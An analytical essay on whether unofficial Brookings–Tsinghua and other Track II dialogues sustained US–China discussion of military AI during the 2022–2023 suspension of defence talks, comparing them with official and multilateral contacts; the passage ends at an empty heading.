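# Did unofficial talks keep US–China contact on military AI alive after August 2022?

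## What Beijing suspended in August 2022 and what is claimed about unofficial talks

In August 2022, days after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled its main talks with the US military. The two countries' top officers did not speak again until December 2023. During this sixteen-month freeze, American and Chinese scholars and former officials kept privately discussing military AI, meaning the use of artificial intelligence in weapons, targeting, command, early warning and other military tasks. The best-documented of these exchanges is a series that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since October 2019.

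People often credit unofficial talks with keeping US–China contact on military AI alive. That view combines three claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

1. *Unofficial talks on military AI continued through the freeze.* The evidence for this is good.
2. *They were the main bilateral venue for the subject.* This is plausible, because official talks on military AI were so scarce, but it fits unofficial talks as a group better than the Brookings–Tsinghua series alone.
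3. *They preserved a contact that would otherwise have been lost.* This has the least support, because Beijing cancelled no talks on AI and its military had already refused to hold any.

### Official, mixed and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort such meetings into tracks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that runs its own dialogues, uses "Track I" only for direct communication between governments. Only Track I talks can commit a state. Military talks resumed, for example, after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them in November 2023. But either government can call off a Track I meeting at short notice, as Beijing did in 2022.

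In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials attend in a private capacity and meet with outside experts. NTI's example is a US–China dialogue on nuclear weapons that two American policy institutes ran in turn until 2019. Think-tank experts, retired officials, and active government and military officials took part. Each side could therefore hear from people who still held posts, though nothing said there bound either government.

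Track II talks exclude serving officials. As an example, NTI cites the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which grew out of unofficial discussions. The example also shows the limit of such talks, since the two sides had to move to official negotiations before they could reach an accord.

R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that "we are not the government". He said governments keep "total deniability" and can take up an idea or drop it. He did not think unofficial (Track II) talks could ever claim more access than official (Track I) talks. Participants in unofficial talks do have time for long discussions and detailed studies, which officials lack.

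Information does pass between the unofficial and official tracks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes an unofficial series of talks without naming its organiser. The American members met Pentagon officials before they flew out and planned to see them again afterwards. One of them, a former senior official, spoke of debriefing old colleagues "over a beer" and hoped the same thing happened on the Chinese side. A government that has cut official talks can therefore still learn what the other side's experts think, but it cannot get an official answer from the other government this way.

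### What Beijing cancelled

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced eight countermeasures on 5 August 2022 (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). Three cancelled defence talks. The other five suspended climate talks and cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal matters, transnational crime and counter-narcotics. None of the eight concerned AI or unofficial exchanges.

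| Cancelled talks | Purpose | Date of return |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre commanders' talks | Direct conversation between the US and Chinese commanders responsible for the western Pacific | 9 September 2024 |
| Defence Policy Coordination Talks | Yearly working-level meeting of the two defence departments | 8–9 January 2024 |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings | Yearly meeting on safety at sea and in the air | April 2024 |

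The maritime meetings are based on a January 1998 agreement, which followed the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. According to the South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi's Taiwan trip*, they cover communication between the navies, search and rescue, and encounters at sea. They had also broken down in 2020, when the US side accused China of skipping the scheduled session and China replied that Washington had tried to force a meeting without an agreed agenda. By contrast, Beijing had never before called off the policy talks, which began in 2005.

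The theatre commanders' talks hardly existed. A theatre command is a regional command of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (China Aerospace Studies Institute, 2022) reproduces the Chinese text of the announcement beside a translation. The Chinese text refers to arranging a phone call between theatre leaders, not to a standing forum. Admiral John Aquilino, who took over US Indo-Pacific Command in 2021, told lawmakers that he had asked throughout his time in the job to meet two of the PLA's theatre commanders, but that they had "yet to accept it" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *China Shows 'Concerning Lack of Interest' in Talks, DOD Says*). When a call finally took place in September 2024, Chinese authorities described it as the first ever, Taipei Times (2024) reported, whereas Bloomberg (2024) called it the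 first since Beijing suspended such talks. Aquilino's testimony and the Chinese wording both favour the Chinese authorities' description, which means that Beijing cancelled two working forums and one plan in 2022.

Of the three, the policy talks were the most likely place for military AI to come up. They usually begin with the details of coming exchanges and then turn to substantive policy, according to Breaking Defense's *'Important step': US, China resume military-to-military policy talks after comms freeze* (2024). But the former Pentagon official Gregory Allen disclosed in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* that the PLA had twice refused to put AI on the agenda before the freeze. The suspension therefore mainly removed a chance to start discussing it.

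### A partial freeze

Both the foreign ministry's list of suspended contacts and the suspension in practice were narrower than the total break that press accounts often describe. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-China military talks on air and maritime safety resume*, for example, reports that Beijing suspended "all such communication" between the militaries.

Inquirer's *The China-US military chill* (2023), a June explainer, describes the military contact that remained. Military attachés at the two embassies could still meet officials. Ship and aircraft crews still communicated when they met, often professionally, though less so at tense moments. A US official said that some lower-level interactions with the PLA had continued. Senior Chinese military intelligence officials and Avril Haines, the US Director of National Intelligence, attended a closed meeting in Singapore in June 2023. The direct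 lines between defence ministers and between chiefs of staff still existed, although the Chinese side did not answer calls on them in the week of Pelosi's visit.

The defence ministers, Lloyd Austin and Wei Fenghe, met in Siem Reap, Cambodia, on 22 November 2022, less than four months into the freeze. Austin requested the meeting, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. defense ministers hold talks on ties in Cambodia* (2022). Radio Free Asia's *US-China defense chiefs hold talks in Cambodia* reports that they spoke for 90 minutes about Taiwan, Ukraine, the South China Sea and the Korean Peninsula. Neither report mentions AI. The meeting contradicts the Los Angeles Times's statement that the top officers' call of December 2023 was the first senior military contact since Pelosi's trip.

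The cancelled channels stayed closed. Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, had been under US sanctions since 2018 over an arms purchase from Russia, and Chinese officials wanted those lifted before he would talk. In June 2023 Austin got only a handshake from him in Singapore. The same month Secretary of State Antony Blinken proposed restoring the channels and Xi refused, according to Wang in *'Substantive' talks between US, Chinese militaries must resume, Pentagon official says*.

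Contact picked up in the second half of 2023. The Washington Times (2023) reported that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, met Ely Ratner, the Pentagon official responsible for the region, in July. By October Ratner was speaking of "some new openings", and the Pentagon was sending a representative to the Xiangshan Forum, Beijing's annual defence conference. According to The Washington Times, the Pentagon hoped to discuss crisis communication with the PLA there. On 6 November the two governments held their first official nuclear arms control talks in nearly five years.

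### Refusals since 2021

The US already had difficulty getting the PLA to talk before Pelosi's trip. In 2023 a senior US defence official said that since 2021 China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for meetings between leaders, several for standing dialogues and nearly ten for working-level contact. Dawn reported this statement along with Beijing's reply that Washington knew very well why military communication was in trouble and should correct its own conduct first.

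This tally comes from one side and doesn't separate refusals before the August 2022 visit from those after it. Other evidence partly fills that gap. Aquilino's unanswered requests go back to 2021, and that August the Carnegie Endowment (2021) described Beijing as less enthusiastic about military communication than about dialogue in general. After reports that Austin had approached a senior Chinese officer, a defence ministry spokesman said that Washington should not claim to want a hotline while building up its forces in the region.

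The pandemic probably also reduced contact. *From Pandemic to Purges* (Saunders and King, 2026) uses a National Defense University dataset of the PLA's contact with all foreign militaries and finds a steep fall from 2020 to 2022, which it links to COVID-19. Some of the thin contact in 2021 and early 2022 may therefore have had little to do with tensions between Beijing and Washington. August 2022 is a poor baseline for measuring what unofficial talks saved, because the official relationship was already failing.

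### How the channels came back

Biden and Xi agreed to restore all three defence channels when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. One paragraph of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covers these channels and high-level military communication in general. A separate paragraph covers government talks on the risks of advanced AI and does not mention the military.

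On 21 December General Charles Q. Brown, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke by video with General Liu Zhenli, chief of the PLA's Joint Staff Department. Breaking Defense treats that call as the formal end of the standoff. The policy talks followed at the Pentagon on 8 and 9 January 2024. *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (Kuramitsu, 2024) lists the subjects both sides reported from the two meetings, which include Ukraine, North Korea and the South China Sea, but not AI.

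The maritime talks resumed in Hawaii in April 2024 with their first in-person meeting since 2019, attended by about 18 senior military and civilian officials from each side. Talks between theatre commanders were the last to resume, when Admiral Samuel Paparo, Aquilino's successor, spoke by video with General Wu Yanan of the PLA's Southern Theatre Command on 9 September. The US command presented the call as a result of the November summit (Smith, 2024, *Readout of Commander U.S. Indo-Pacific Command call with PLA Southern Theater Commander*). The freeze therefore lasted sixteen months if it ended with the top officers' call, or twenty-five if it ended with the theatre commanders' call.

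### Who claims what for the unofficial talks

The organisers claim less than the common account does. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the first official AI talks in May 2024, they wrote that their efforts had "sustained productive engagements" despite growing rivalry and a pandemic. They added that they had worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. They did not call their series the main link, and neither did Edelman in 2026.

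Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, came closer to describing the talks as a way to preserve contact at a January 2025 Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). She said that governments might not be ready to discuss the subject directly, so scholars should go ahead, and that the channel should stay open however bad relations became. But she meant the channel between the experts themselves, and she conceded that new sanctions made their meetings harder. Chris Meserole, who helped found the series while at Brookings, recalled at the same event that the two countries had communicated very little, especially on AI, when the idea took shape in about 2018. By his account, the founders set out to create a channel where hardly any existed, about four years before Beijing's cancellations in August 2022.

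Soon after the November 2023 summit, an outside commentary in the online magazine China-US Focus made a stronger claim. It predicted that the most productive talks on AI and military security would "likely continue to occur in non-governmental (Track II) dialogues". The word "continue" implies that this was already so, but the claim is about which talks were most productive, not which were the main link, and it refers to Track II in general. The Quincy Institute's *How to Break the Impasse in U.S.-China Crisis Communication* (2023), written in the middle of the freeze, similarly contrasts official crisis management, which consisted mainly of communication links and non-binding agreements, with the detailed dialogues and simulations that unofficial and mixed groups had conducted for years. That essay concerns crises in general, not AI.

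Unofficial status also did not guarantee that Chinese participants would talk. In its November 2022 annual report on China, the Pentagon complained that Chinese officials were reluctant to discuss nuclear, cyber and space risks "in official or unofficial dialogue". That list did not include AI, but the complaint is a reason to check what the unofficial meetings on AI covered before crediting them with more than their organisers do.

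## The case for the claim and the record of the unofficial meetings

The people who run the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue defend it mainly as a way to keep the two countries from misreading each other. Chris Meserole set out the argument at the January 2025 Brookings webinar. In an arms race, each state builds up because its rival does, and the two can end up in a war neither wanted. Meserole thinks AI adds a further danger, because if each side believes the other doesn't understand how AI systems fail, each has a reason to skimp on safeguards and rush weapons into service. Regular contact lets both sides show they do understand. The founders began with two countries because, on Meserole's reading of nuclear history, norms formed first between the leading powers and then spread.

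Xiao Qian wants scholars to work ahead of their governments so that the research is ready when officials need it. She was encouraged that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, added that unofficial dialogues can keep communication open when official diplomacy runs into trouble. They also expected the new official AI dialogue to take up civilian governance more readily than military questions, leaving the military questions to unofficial talks.

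Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, and Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence who heads the American delegation, point to the series' results as well as its survival. In their Brookings commentary, they listed several principles the two teams had come to share. AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the duties to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm. Humans should oversee such weapons, and a human must make the final decision to use nuclear ones. Hass was more guarded in Brookings' 2026 podcast, where he called progress "very jagged" and recalled meetings that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden advances.

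All of these people belong to the project they are defending, so the dates and contents of the meetings are better evidence than their recollections.

### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

The series grew out of a session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in July 2019. Xiao recalled that Brookings then approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, about bilateral talks. Fu and John Allen, a retired US general who was then president of Brookings, launched the project, and the first round took place in Beijing that October. The project was privately funded by the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation of Australian businessman Andrew Forrest. Later in-person rounds took place in third countries such as Germany and Italy.

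At first the organisers kept the talks private to take pressure off the participants. Meserole also credited the dinners and side conversations at the early meetings. The pandemic soon forced the teams onto video, but by then they knew each other.

Before the initial rounds, the two sides exchanged memos on set topics. Meserole thought the most useful were those on failure modes, the ways AI systems typically go wrong, because they showed each team that its counterparts understood the technology. This directly addressed the worry about cut corners, but only in part, because the memos showed what the scholars understood, and the people who decide when to field a weapon may know less or care less.

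The teams also worked through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, took care that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. She began with short hypotheticals. When the teams could meet in person, she moved on to games in which Americans and Chinese sat on the same side and tried to stop an AI error in a conventional war from escalating. The Chinese wrote some of the scenarios, and Schneider learned from their choices what they considered most dangerous. The games also showed where the two sides disagreed or misjudged each other.

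CISS reported that at a round held in October 2021, before the freeze, participants discussed five hypothetical cases of escalation involving autonomy and AI. In April 2022 they turned to rules for using lethal autonomous weapons and to confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification or shared definitions that lower the risk of one side misreading the other. They concluded that they had to agree on the rules before they could discuss the measures, according to CISS (2022). That order slows the work because the rules are harder to agree on.

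### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The teams found early on that they used the same words to mean different things, so they decided to write glossaries. Each side compiled its own definitions rather than seeking joint ones, drawing where it could on its government's documents. The two sides published their glossaries in parallel on 30 August 2024.

The two definitions of "autonomous weapon" differ widely. In the Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts adopt the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A weapon still counts as autonomous if its operator is able to override it.

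The Chinese experts, in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), follow a paper that China submitted to UN talks in 2022. It divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. To be unacceptable, a weapon must have at least these five features:

- It carries a payload that can kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission.
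- Nobody can stop it after activation.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what humans predicted.

An acceptable weapon always stays under human control, and people can intervene at any time.

A drone that finds and attacks radar stations by itself, but that its crew can call off, is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. Under the Chinese definition it is not an unacceptable autonomous weapon, because the crew can stop it and it does not kill indiscriminately. An American who heard a Chinese counterpart endorse a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons could therefore think that China was giving up far more than it was. If nobody could recall the drone after launch, but it still attacked only radars and did not learn, it would fit neither the unacceptable nor the acceptable Chinese class, because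 it would lack two of the five features of an unacceptable weapon but fail the requirement that people can intervene at any time in an acceptable one.

Both definitions were public before the glossaries appeared, so the teams disclosed nothing new about either government's position. They added a comparison of the two definitions, but Xiao and Zhu reported in April 2024 that the two sides still differed over how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence.

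### Meetings before, during and after the freeze

CISS has published short reports on most of the rounds, including CISS (2023) on Milan, CISS (2024) on Bali and CISS (2024) on Venice. The twelfth round appears in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) and the thirteenth in a CISS news item (2025). Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count fourteen rounds by June 2026.

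| Meeting | Date | Place | Relation to the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 23 October 2019 | Beijing | Before |
| Second round | 14 February 2020 | Munich | Before |
| Third round | 31 October 2020 | Video | Before |
| Fourth round | 20 April 2021 | Video | Before |
| Fifth round | 30 October 2021 | Video | Before |
| Sixth round | 7 April 2022 | Video | Before |
| Seventh round | Between 7 April 2022 and 10 August 2023 | Not stated | Probably during |
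| Terminology group, first meeting | 10 August 2023 | Video | During |
| Terminology group, second meeting | 19 September 2023 | Video | During |
| Eighth round | 29 September 2023 | Milan | During |
| Ninth round | 18 February 2024 | Munich | After |
| Tenth round | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali | After |
| Eleventh round | 7 October 2024 | Venice | After |
| Twelfth round | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich | After |
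| Thirteenth round | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | After |
| Fourteenth round | By June 2026 | Not stated | After |

Either one or two full rounds took place during the freeze, depending on when the seventh was held. CISS (2023) reported that participants founded the terminology group at the seventh round and that the group first met on 10 August 2023, but gave no date for the round. It probably fell within the freeze. If it had come before the freeze, it would have followed the sixth round within four months, and only one previous gap had been that short. The new group would also have waited a year for its first meeting. An interim report, CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), gives February 2023 as the date by which the teams had jointly interpreted 25 terms. That date doesn't help to date the seventh round, because the group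 had not yet met by then and the year is probably a mistake for 2024.

The series clearly slowed. Rounds came about every six months before the freeze, but only the seventh took place in the nearly eighteen months between the sixth round and Milan. Three more followed Milan in little over a year. Xiao and Zhu wrote that the teams held two dialogues a year even at the lowest point in relations. That is about right as an average for the whole series, but 2022 and 2023 had three rounds in total instead of four.

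The pace of the meetings may therefore have followed official relations. The Milan round came when official contact was already picking up, and the quickest run of meetings came after the presidents' summit of November 2023. The later nine-month gap between the twelfth and thirteenth rounds also fits, since the thirteenth took place soon after Xi and Donald Trump met in Busan. Fourteen rounds are too few to prove the pattern, and other causes are possible. Kahl replaced Allen as head of the American side at about the time of the freeze, which may have delayed the talks by some months. The pandemic is a weaker explanation for the earlier gap, since the teams had already held four rounds by video.

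But counting only full rounds understates the contact. CISS (2023) reported that the terminology group used its second meeting to go through 25 entries that appeared on both sides' lists and to prepare the Milan agenda. Nine days earlier, the Chinese experts had met on their own to review the first seven rounds. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined through the terminology group, said that substantive dialogue between the two countries had become increasingly difficult at one point and that definitions gave the experts "conceptual meeting points". The teams seem to have been able to continue working on definitions when harder subjects stalled. Xiao admitted that tension between the two countries had limited their progress.

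All the joint meetings with firm dates during the freeze took place between 10 August and 29 September 2023. For the first year after Pelosi's visit, the case that this series kept contact going depends on the undated seventh round.

### Who attended the Milan round

More than thirty people took part in Milan. Kahl, who had left the Pentagon that summer, gave a speech. Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic chaired a session on military uses of AI, in which the experts discussed mixed swarms of drones and large language models. Meserole closed the meeting together with Zhu Qichao, deputy director of a strategic studies institute at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Zhu had led the Chinese project team at the fifth and sixth rounds.

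The best single piece of evidence for the claim is that Zhu, a researcher from a PLA university, discussed military AI with a recent senior Pentagon official while the main defence channels were still closed. Zhu is very unlikely to have taken part without permission, which suggests that someone in the PLA was willing to let the conversation continue.

Later membership lists show more such links. The interim report of April 2024 names two retired PLA senior colonels, Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling, both formerly of China's National Defense University, and adds that a few important members "prefer not to be identified". The Chinese-language glossary, CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), lists Zhu and another academic from his university, Xie Haibin. Both lists date from after the freeze, so they do not prove that the same people were active during it. The American side also had military academics, such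 as Jackie Kerr of the US National Defense University, who helped chair the session on terminology in Bali.

Xiao and Zhu Rongsheng wrote that the organisers invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. The series was therefore closer to government than its unofficial (Track II) label suggests. American participants could hear how researchers at PLA institutions thought about AI, and those researchers could take American ideas back.

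But this was not contact with the PLA's command. A university researcher could not accept a rule on the PLA's behalf, confirm what it had deployed or answer a call in a crisis. When a journalist asked at the 2025 webinar how the two militaries' approaches to AI compared, Schneider replied that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either military. She added that the US had published its policies on military AI, while the participants were still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. The Americans therefore had little official Chinese text for checking what their counterparts told them.

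### The series with Jack Shanahan

A second unofficial series, like the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, concerned how armed forces use AI. Its best-known American member, who joined around 2020, is Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The meetings discussed in *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) instead aim to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI in general.

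DefenseScoop did not name the organisers, but documents from the talks suggest who they were. When Shanahan joined, the participants were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, convened Chinese, American and other experts over two years to draft such a code. The group Shanahan joined then moved on to weapons testing. A white paper on that subject is summarised in *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where Shanahan is a fellow. CNAS refers readers to INHR, a non-governmental organisation, for the full paper. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue and CNAS describe the participants in almost the same words, and the topics match Shanahan's account. These were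 very probably a single series of talks, which the Geneva centre convened at first and INHR and CNAS later supported.

The participants began discussing testing through a role-play involving two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. In the scenario, one country's weapon hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot, and the first country blames the algorithm. The players realised that in a tense relationship nobody would believe this explanation unless that country had already done extensive work on safety and transparency. A former senior US official who took part said the exercise was an "eye-opener" for the Chinese members, who had preferred to discuss broad principles.

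That led the group to discuss accident investigation. Neither country would let the other's investigators examine one of its weapons, so the participants looked for standards that would give each side some confidence that the other had found the cause of an accident and would keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. In one uncomfortable discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested a 75% safety level and asked whether that would mean "One dead American?" The official who told the story was unsure whether the participant was joking.

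The December 2024 white paper lists 22 practices for militaries, such as testing AI systems under conditions close to those they expect in use and planning for catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command systems. For accidents, the experts recommended only that governments "consider" standards for investigating serious incidents. The American members had hoped to finalise the testing standards at a meeting in Thailand in May 2024, held at the same time as the first official AI talks in Geneva, so the paper took about half a year longer than they had planned.

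CNAS says the paper took nearly two years of discussion and revision, so the group must have begun work on it around early 2023, during the freeze. This partly fills the gap in the Brookings–Tsinghua record before August 2023, although CNAS gives no dates for individual meetings. It is good evidence that American and Chinese experts were still discussing military AI at that time, but weaker evidence of a bilateral link, because Europeans, Indians and others also took part.

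## The case against the claim and the official contacts on military AI

Unofficial talks could not have kept US–China contact on military AI alive unless that contact already existed. No official US–China military dialogue on AI is known from before August 2022, and DefenseScoop describes the Geneva meeting of May 2024 as the two governments' first official bilateral talks on AI of any kind. If that is right, the two militaries lost a good deal of other contact because of Pelosi's visit, but no existing talks on AI.

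The Pentagon's list of contacts supports this objection. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2022), the Department of Defense's annual report, published that November, records four exchanges with the PLA in 2021: the policy talks, the maritime talks, a meeting on records of missing American servicemen and a briefing on the annual report. AI was not among the Pentagon's stated priorities for the year, which were Chinese behaviour in the region, crisis management, and strategic risk in the nuclear, cyber and space fields. The PLA also declined to hold a second meeting of a working group on crisis communication, where the two sides might have discussed AI accidents.

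### Two requests and two refusals

Gregory Allen's account suggests that AI was deliberately left off the agenda. Allen was director of strategy and policy at the Joint AI Center, the Pentagon office that Shanahan had led. In his CSIS commentary, he wrote that the Pentagon had twice asked the Chinese military to discuss reducing the risks of AI, and that it refused both times to allow the topic on the agenda. He worried about accidents such as a Chinese early warning system wrongly reporting an American surprise attack, which could lead Beijing to launch what it believed was a counterattack. A US national commission on AI had recommended in March 2021 that the Pentagon discuss AI's effect on crisis stability with the Chinese military.

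Allen published in May 2022, more than two months before Pelosi's visit, so the visit cannot explain the refusals he describes. His account is therefore the strongest evidence against the idea that unofficial talks preserved an official contact.

This account comes from Allen alone, and he did not say when the Pentagon made the requests, at which meetings, or what reasons the PLA gave. He wrote that the refusals were unclassified but that the US government had not publicly acknowledged them, and neither government is known to have confirmed or denied them since. Still, his account is probably accurate, because his job put him in a position to know and the PLA was turning down other Pentagon proposals in the same period.

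Allen suspected that China had little to gain from talking, because Washington was already publishing a lot about its own safeguards and Beijing won praise for calling for dialogue without disclosing anything. Ryan Fedasiuk wrote in CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) that retired Chinese military leaders had told him the Pentagon's principles for "responsible AI" were a bad-faith attempt to avoid multilateral negotiations on limiting autonomous weapons. If serving officers agreed, they may have seen a bilateral dialogue as another way around the UN. On either explanation, the obstacle existed before the freeze and would remain after the defence channels reopened.

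### Who can speak for the PLA

Chinese diplomats talked about military AI in public, especially at the UN, but Allen argued that this could not replace talks with the PLA. The foreign ministry is part of the government, while the PLA belongs to the Communist Party, so the ministry is not in a strong position to speak for the armed forces, even though Xi heads both. Even so, one of the ministry's arms control officials led the Chinese delegation to a military AI summit in Spain in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

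Allen's argument implies that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue could not substitute for military talks, because if the foreign ministry cannot commit the PLA, a university centre certainly can't. The argument is weaker against the dialogue as a source of information. Zhu Qichao, who attended the Milan round, works for a PLA university, so in that respect the Americans there had a more direct link to the PLA than they would have had in a meeting with Chinese diplomats.

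But what PLA researchers say may be a poor guide to what the PLA will do. In February 2023, during the freeze, Zhu Qichao and Wang Wenjia wrote in the Chinese newspaper Global Times that China, the US and Russia should talk more and explore confidence-building measures to keep misused AI from escalating a conflict. Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, had made a similar appeal in the New York Times in 2020. Allen cited Zhou's article as an example of the gap between what Chinese figures said in public and what the PLA would accept in private. An American who heard the same views at an unofficial meeting would have had the same reason for caution.

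### The Pentagon's finding of November 2022

The Pentagon's 2022 report suggests that some unofficial talks ran into this reluctance too. Its complaint about nuclear, cyber and space risks applied to both official and unofficial dialogue, though "particularly in defense channels". Michael Chase, who had led the American side at the 2021 policy talks, made a similar complaint. Erickson (2022), in *The Pentagon's 2022 China Military Power Report*, quotes him as saying that China also had a long record of cancelling planned exchanges to send political signals. China's defence ministry responded to the report by telling Washington to reflect on its own nuclear policy, according to PLA Daily (2022).

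The finding is limited evidence about military AI because it does not mention AI, although the same report elsewhere discusses the PLA's plans for AI. The three subjects it names are the ones the Pentagon had chosen to press in 2021, so the omission is little evidence of whether Chinese officials would discuss AI. The finding is also a complaint about officials, so it applies most directly to mixed (Track 1.5) meetings and doesn't contradict the evidence that Chinese scholars worked through AI crises with Americans.

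The same reluctance continued after the freeze ended. In December 2024, a year after the top officers' call, Ely Ratner said contact had improved, but the two militaries were still not having the discussions they needed on space, cyber and nuclear risks, according to Defense One's *US military needs to talk to China on space, cyber issues* (2024). The PLA can still decline to discuss a particular subject after a defence channel is restored.

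### Official meetings that both countries attended

Another objection is that official contact on military AI did continue during the freeze, in meetings with many other countries.

| Meeting | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN expert talks on autonomous weapons, Geneva | 2022, ending in July | Proposed "good practices" with allies | Proposed its "unacceptable" and "acceptable" classes |
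| Summit on military AI, The Hague | 15–16 February 2023 | Signed the call to action | Signed the call to action |
| UN expert talks on autonomous weapons, Geneva | 6–10 March and 15–19 May 2023 | Opposed stricter requirements, accepted a short final text | Opposed the draft definition, accepted the same text |
| UN Security Council meeting on AI, New York | 18 July 2023 | Made a statement | Made a statement |
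| UN General Assembly committee vote on autonomous weapons, New York | 1 November 2023 | Voted in favour | Abstained |
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | Signed the declaration | Signed the declaration |

The Netherlands and South Korea organised a summit in The Hague, the first devoted entirely to military AI, which about 2,000 people attended. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 states behind the summit's call to action, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia, which Zhu and Wang say was not invited. South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* puts the number above 60 and says the text was not legally binding.

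The two countries then took different approaches. CGTN (2023) reported that Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins presented an American framework for military AI and said the US was "open to engagement with any country" that wanted to join. China recommended working through the UN. Wang reported that China was not among the 45 countries that joined the American declaration that November.

A March 2023 report from CISS names two Pentagon officials, Diane Staheli and Michael Horowitz, who explained American policy at the summit, but no PLA speaker. It also quotes a senior US defence official who complained to the press during the summit that China and Russia had not published their procedures for keeping military AI safe. The report responds that the US had more technology and experience and so naturally wrote its rules sooner, and that such accusations made cooperation harder. The two sides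 conducted this serious argument through a journalist and a think-tank report.

**The UN weapons talks** came closest to a negotiation. They take place under a 1980s treaty on conventional weapons and work by consensus, so any country can block a text. Boulanin's *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* reports that in May 2023 the chair circulated an ambitious draft that defined autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does. China objected that the wording was not clear enough, and Russia also opposed the draft.

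The US objected to other parts of the text, including a requirement that weapons be predictable, explainable and traceable. Its reason was that existing humanitarian law does not use those terms, although the Pentagon had adopted similar principles for itself. The US and Britain also opposed requiring that operators be able, where feasible, to interrupt or disable a weapon. China's "acceptable" class depends on that ability, so the two countries had a real difference here. The final text avoided it by saying only that "control" is needed to comply with international law. The official talks thus ran into the same dispute over definitions as the scholars did.

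According to the Security Council's record of the July 2023 meeting, the Chinese and American representatives, Zhang Jun and Jeffrey DeLaurentis, spoke consecutively. Zhang said that countries must make sure machines do not kill on their own and that people can press the stop button at critical moments. He opposed using AI to seek military hegemony and criticised unnamed developed countries for building technological barriers. DeLaurentis said that military AI must answer to a human chain of command and urged every state to endorse the American declaration, but he did not respond to Zhang. The meeting produced nothing for either country to sign.

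The Bletchley summit in Britain is the weakest example of official contact on military AI. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, and the US sent Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Both countries signed the declaration, but Boulanin describes the summit as a forum on the risks of civilian AI, so it counts as official contact on AI but not on military AI.

### Bilateral diplomacy in 2023

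US and Chinese diplomats had several chances to discuss military AI in 2023, including Blinken's visit to Beijing in June and the nuclear arms control talks of 6 November, but there is no public sign that they did so at either. On 14 November, the day before Biden and Xi met, Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* still described an official AI channel as one the two sides were expected to create.

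Officials must have discussed AI in some form while preparing for the summit, because the presidents agreed there to hold talks on it. They may even have discussed its use in weapons. Before the summit, the South China Morning Post reported that the leaders would pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and autonomous drones, but the White House readout contained no such pledge. At most, then, there was some unpublicised official contact in the last weeks before the summit.

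Sun and Liu (2024), two CISS researchers, gave a similar account soon afterwards in *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI*. They wrote that China and the US had so far built multilateral and unofficial (Track II) channels, and presented both as foundations for the direct government talks still to come.

### Which contacts count

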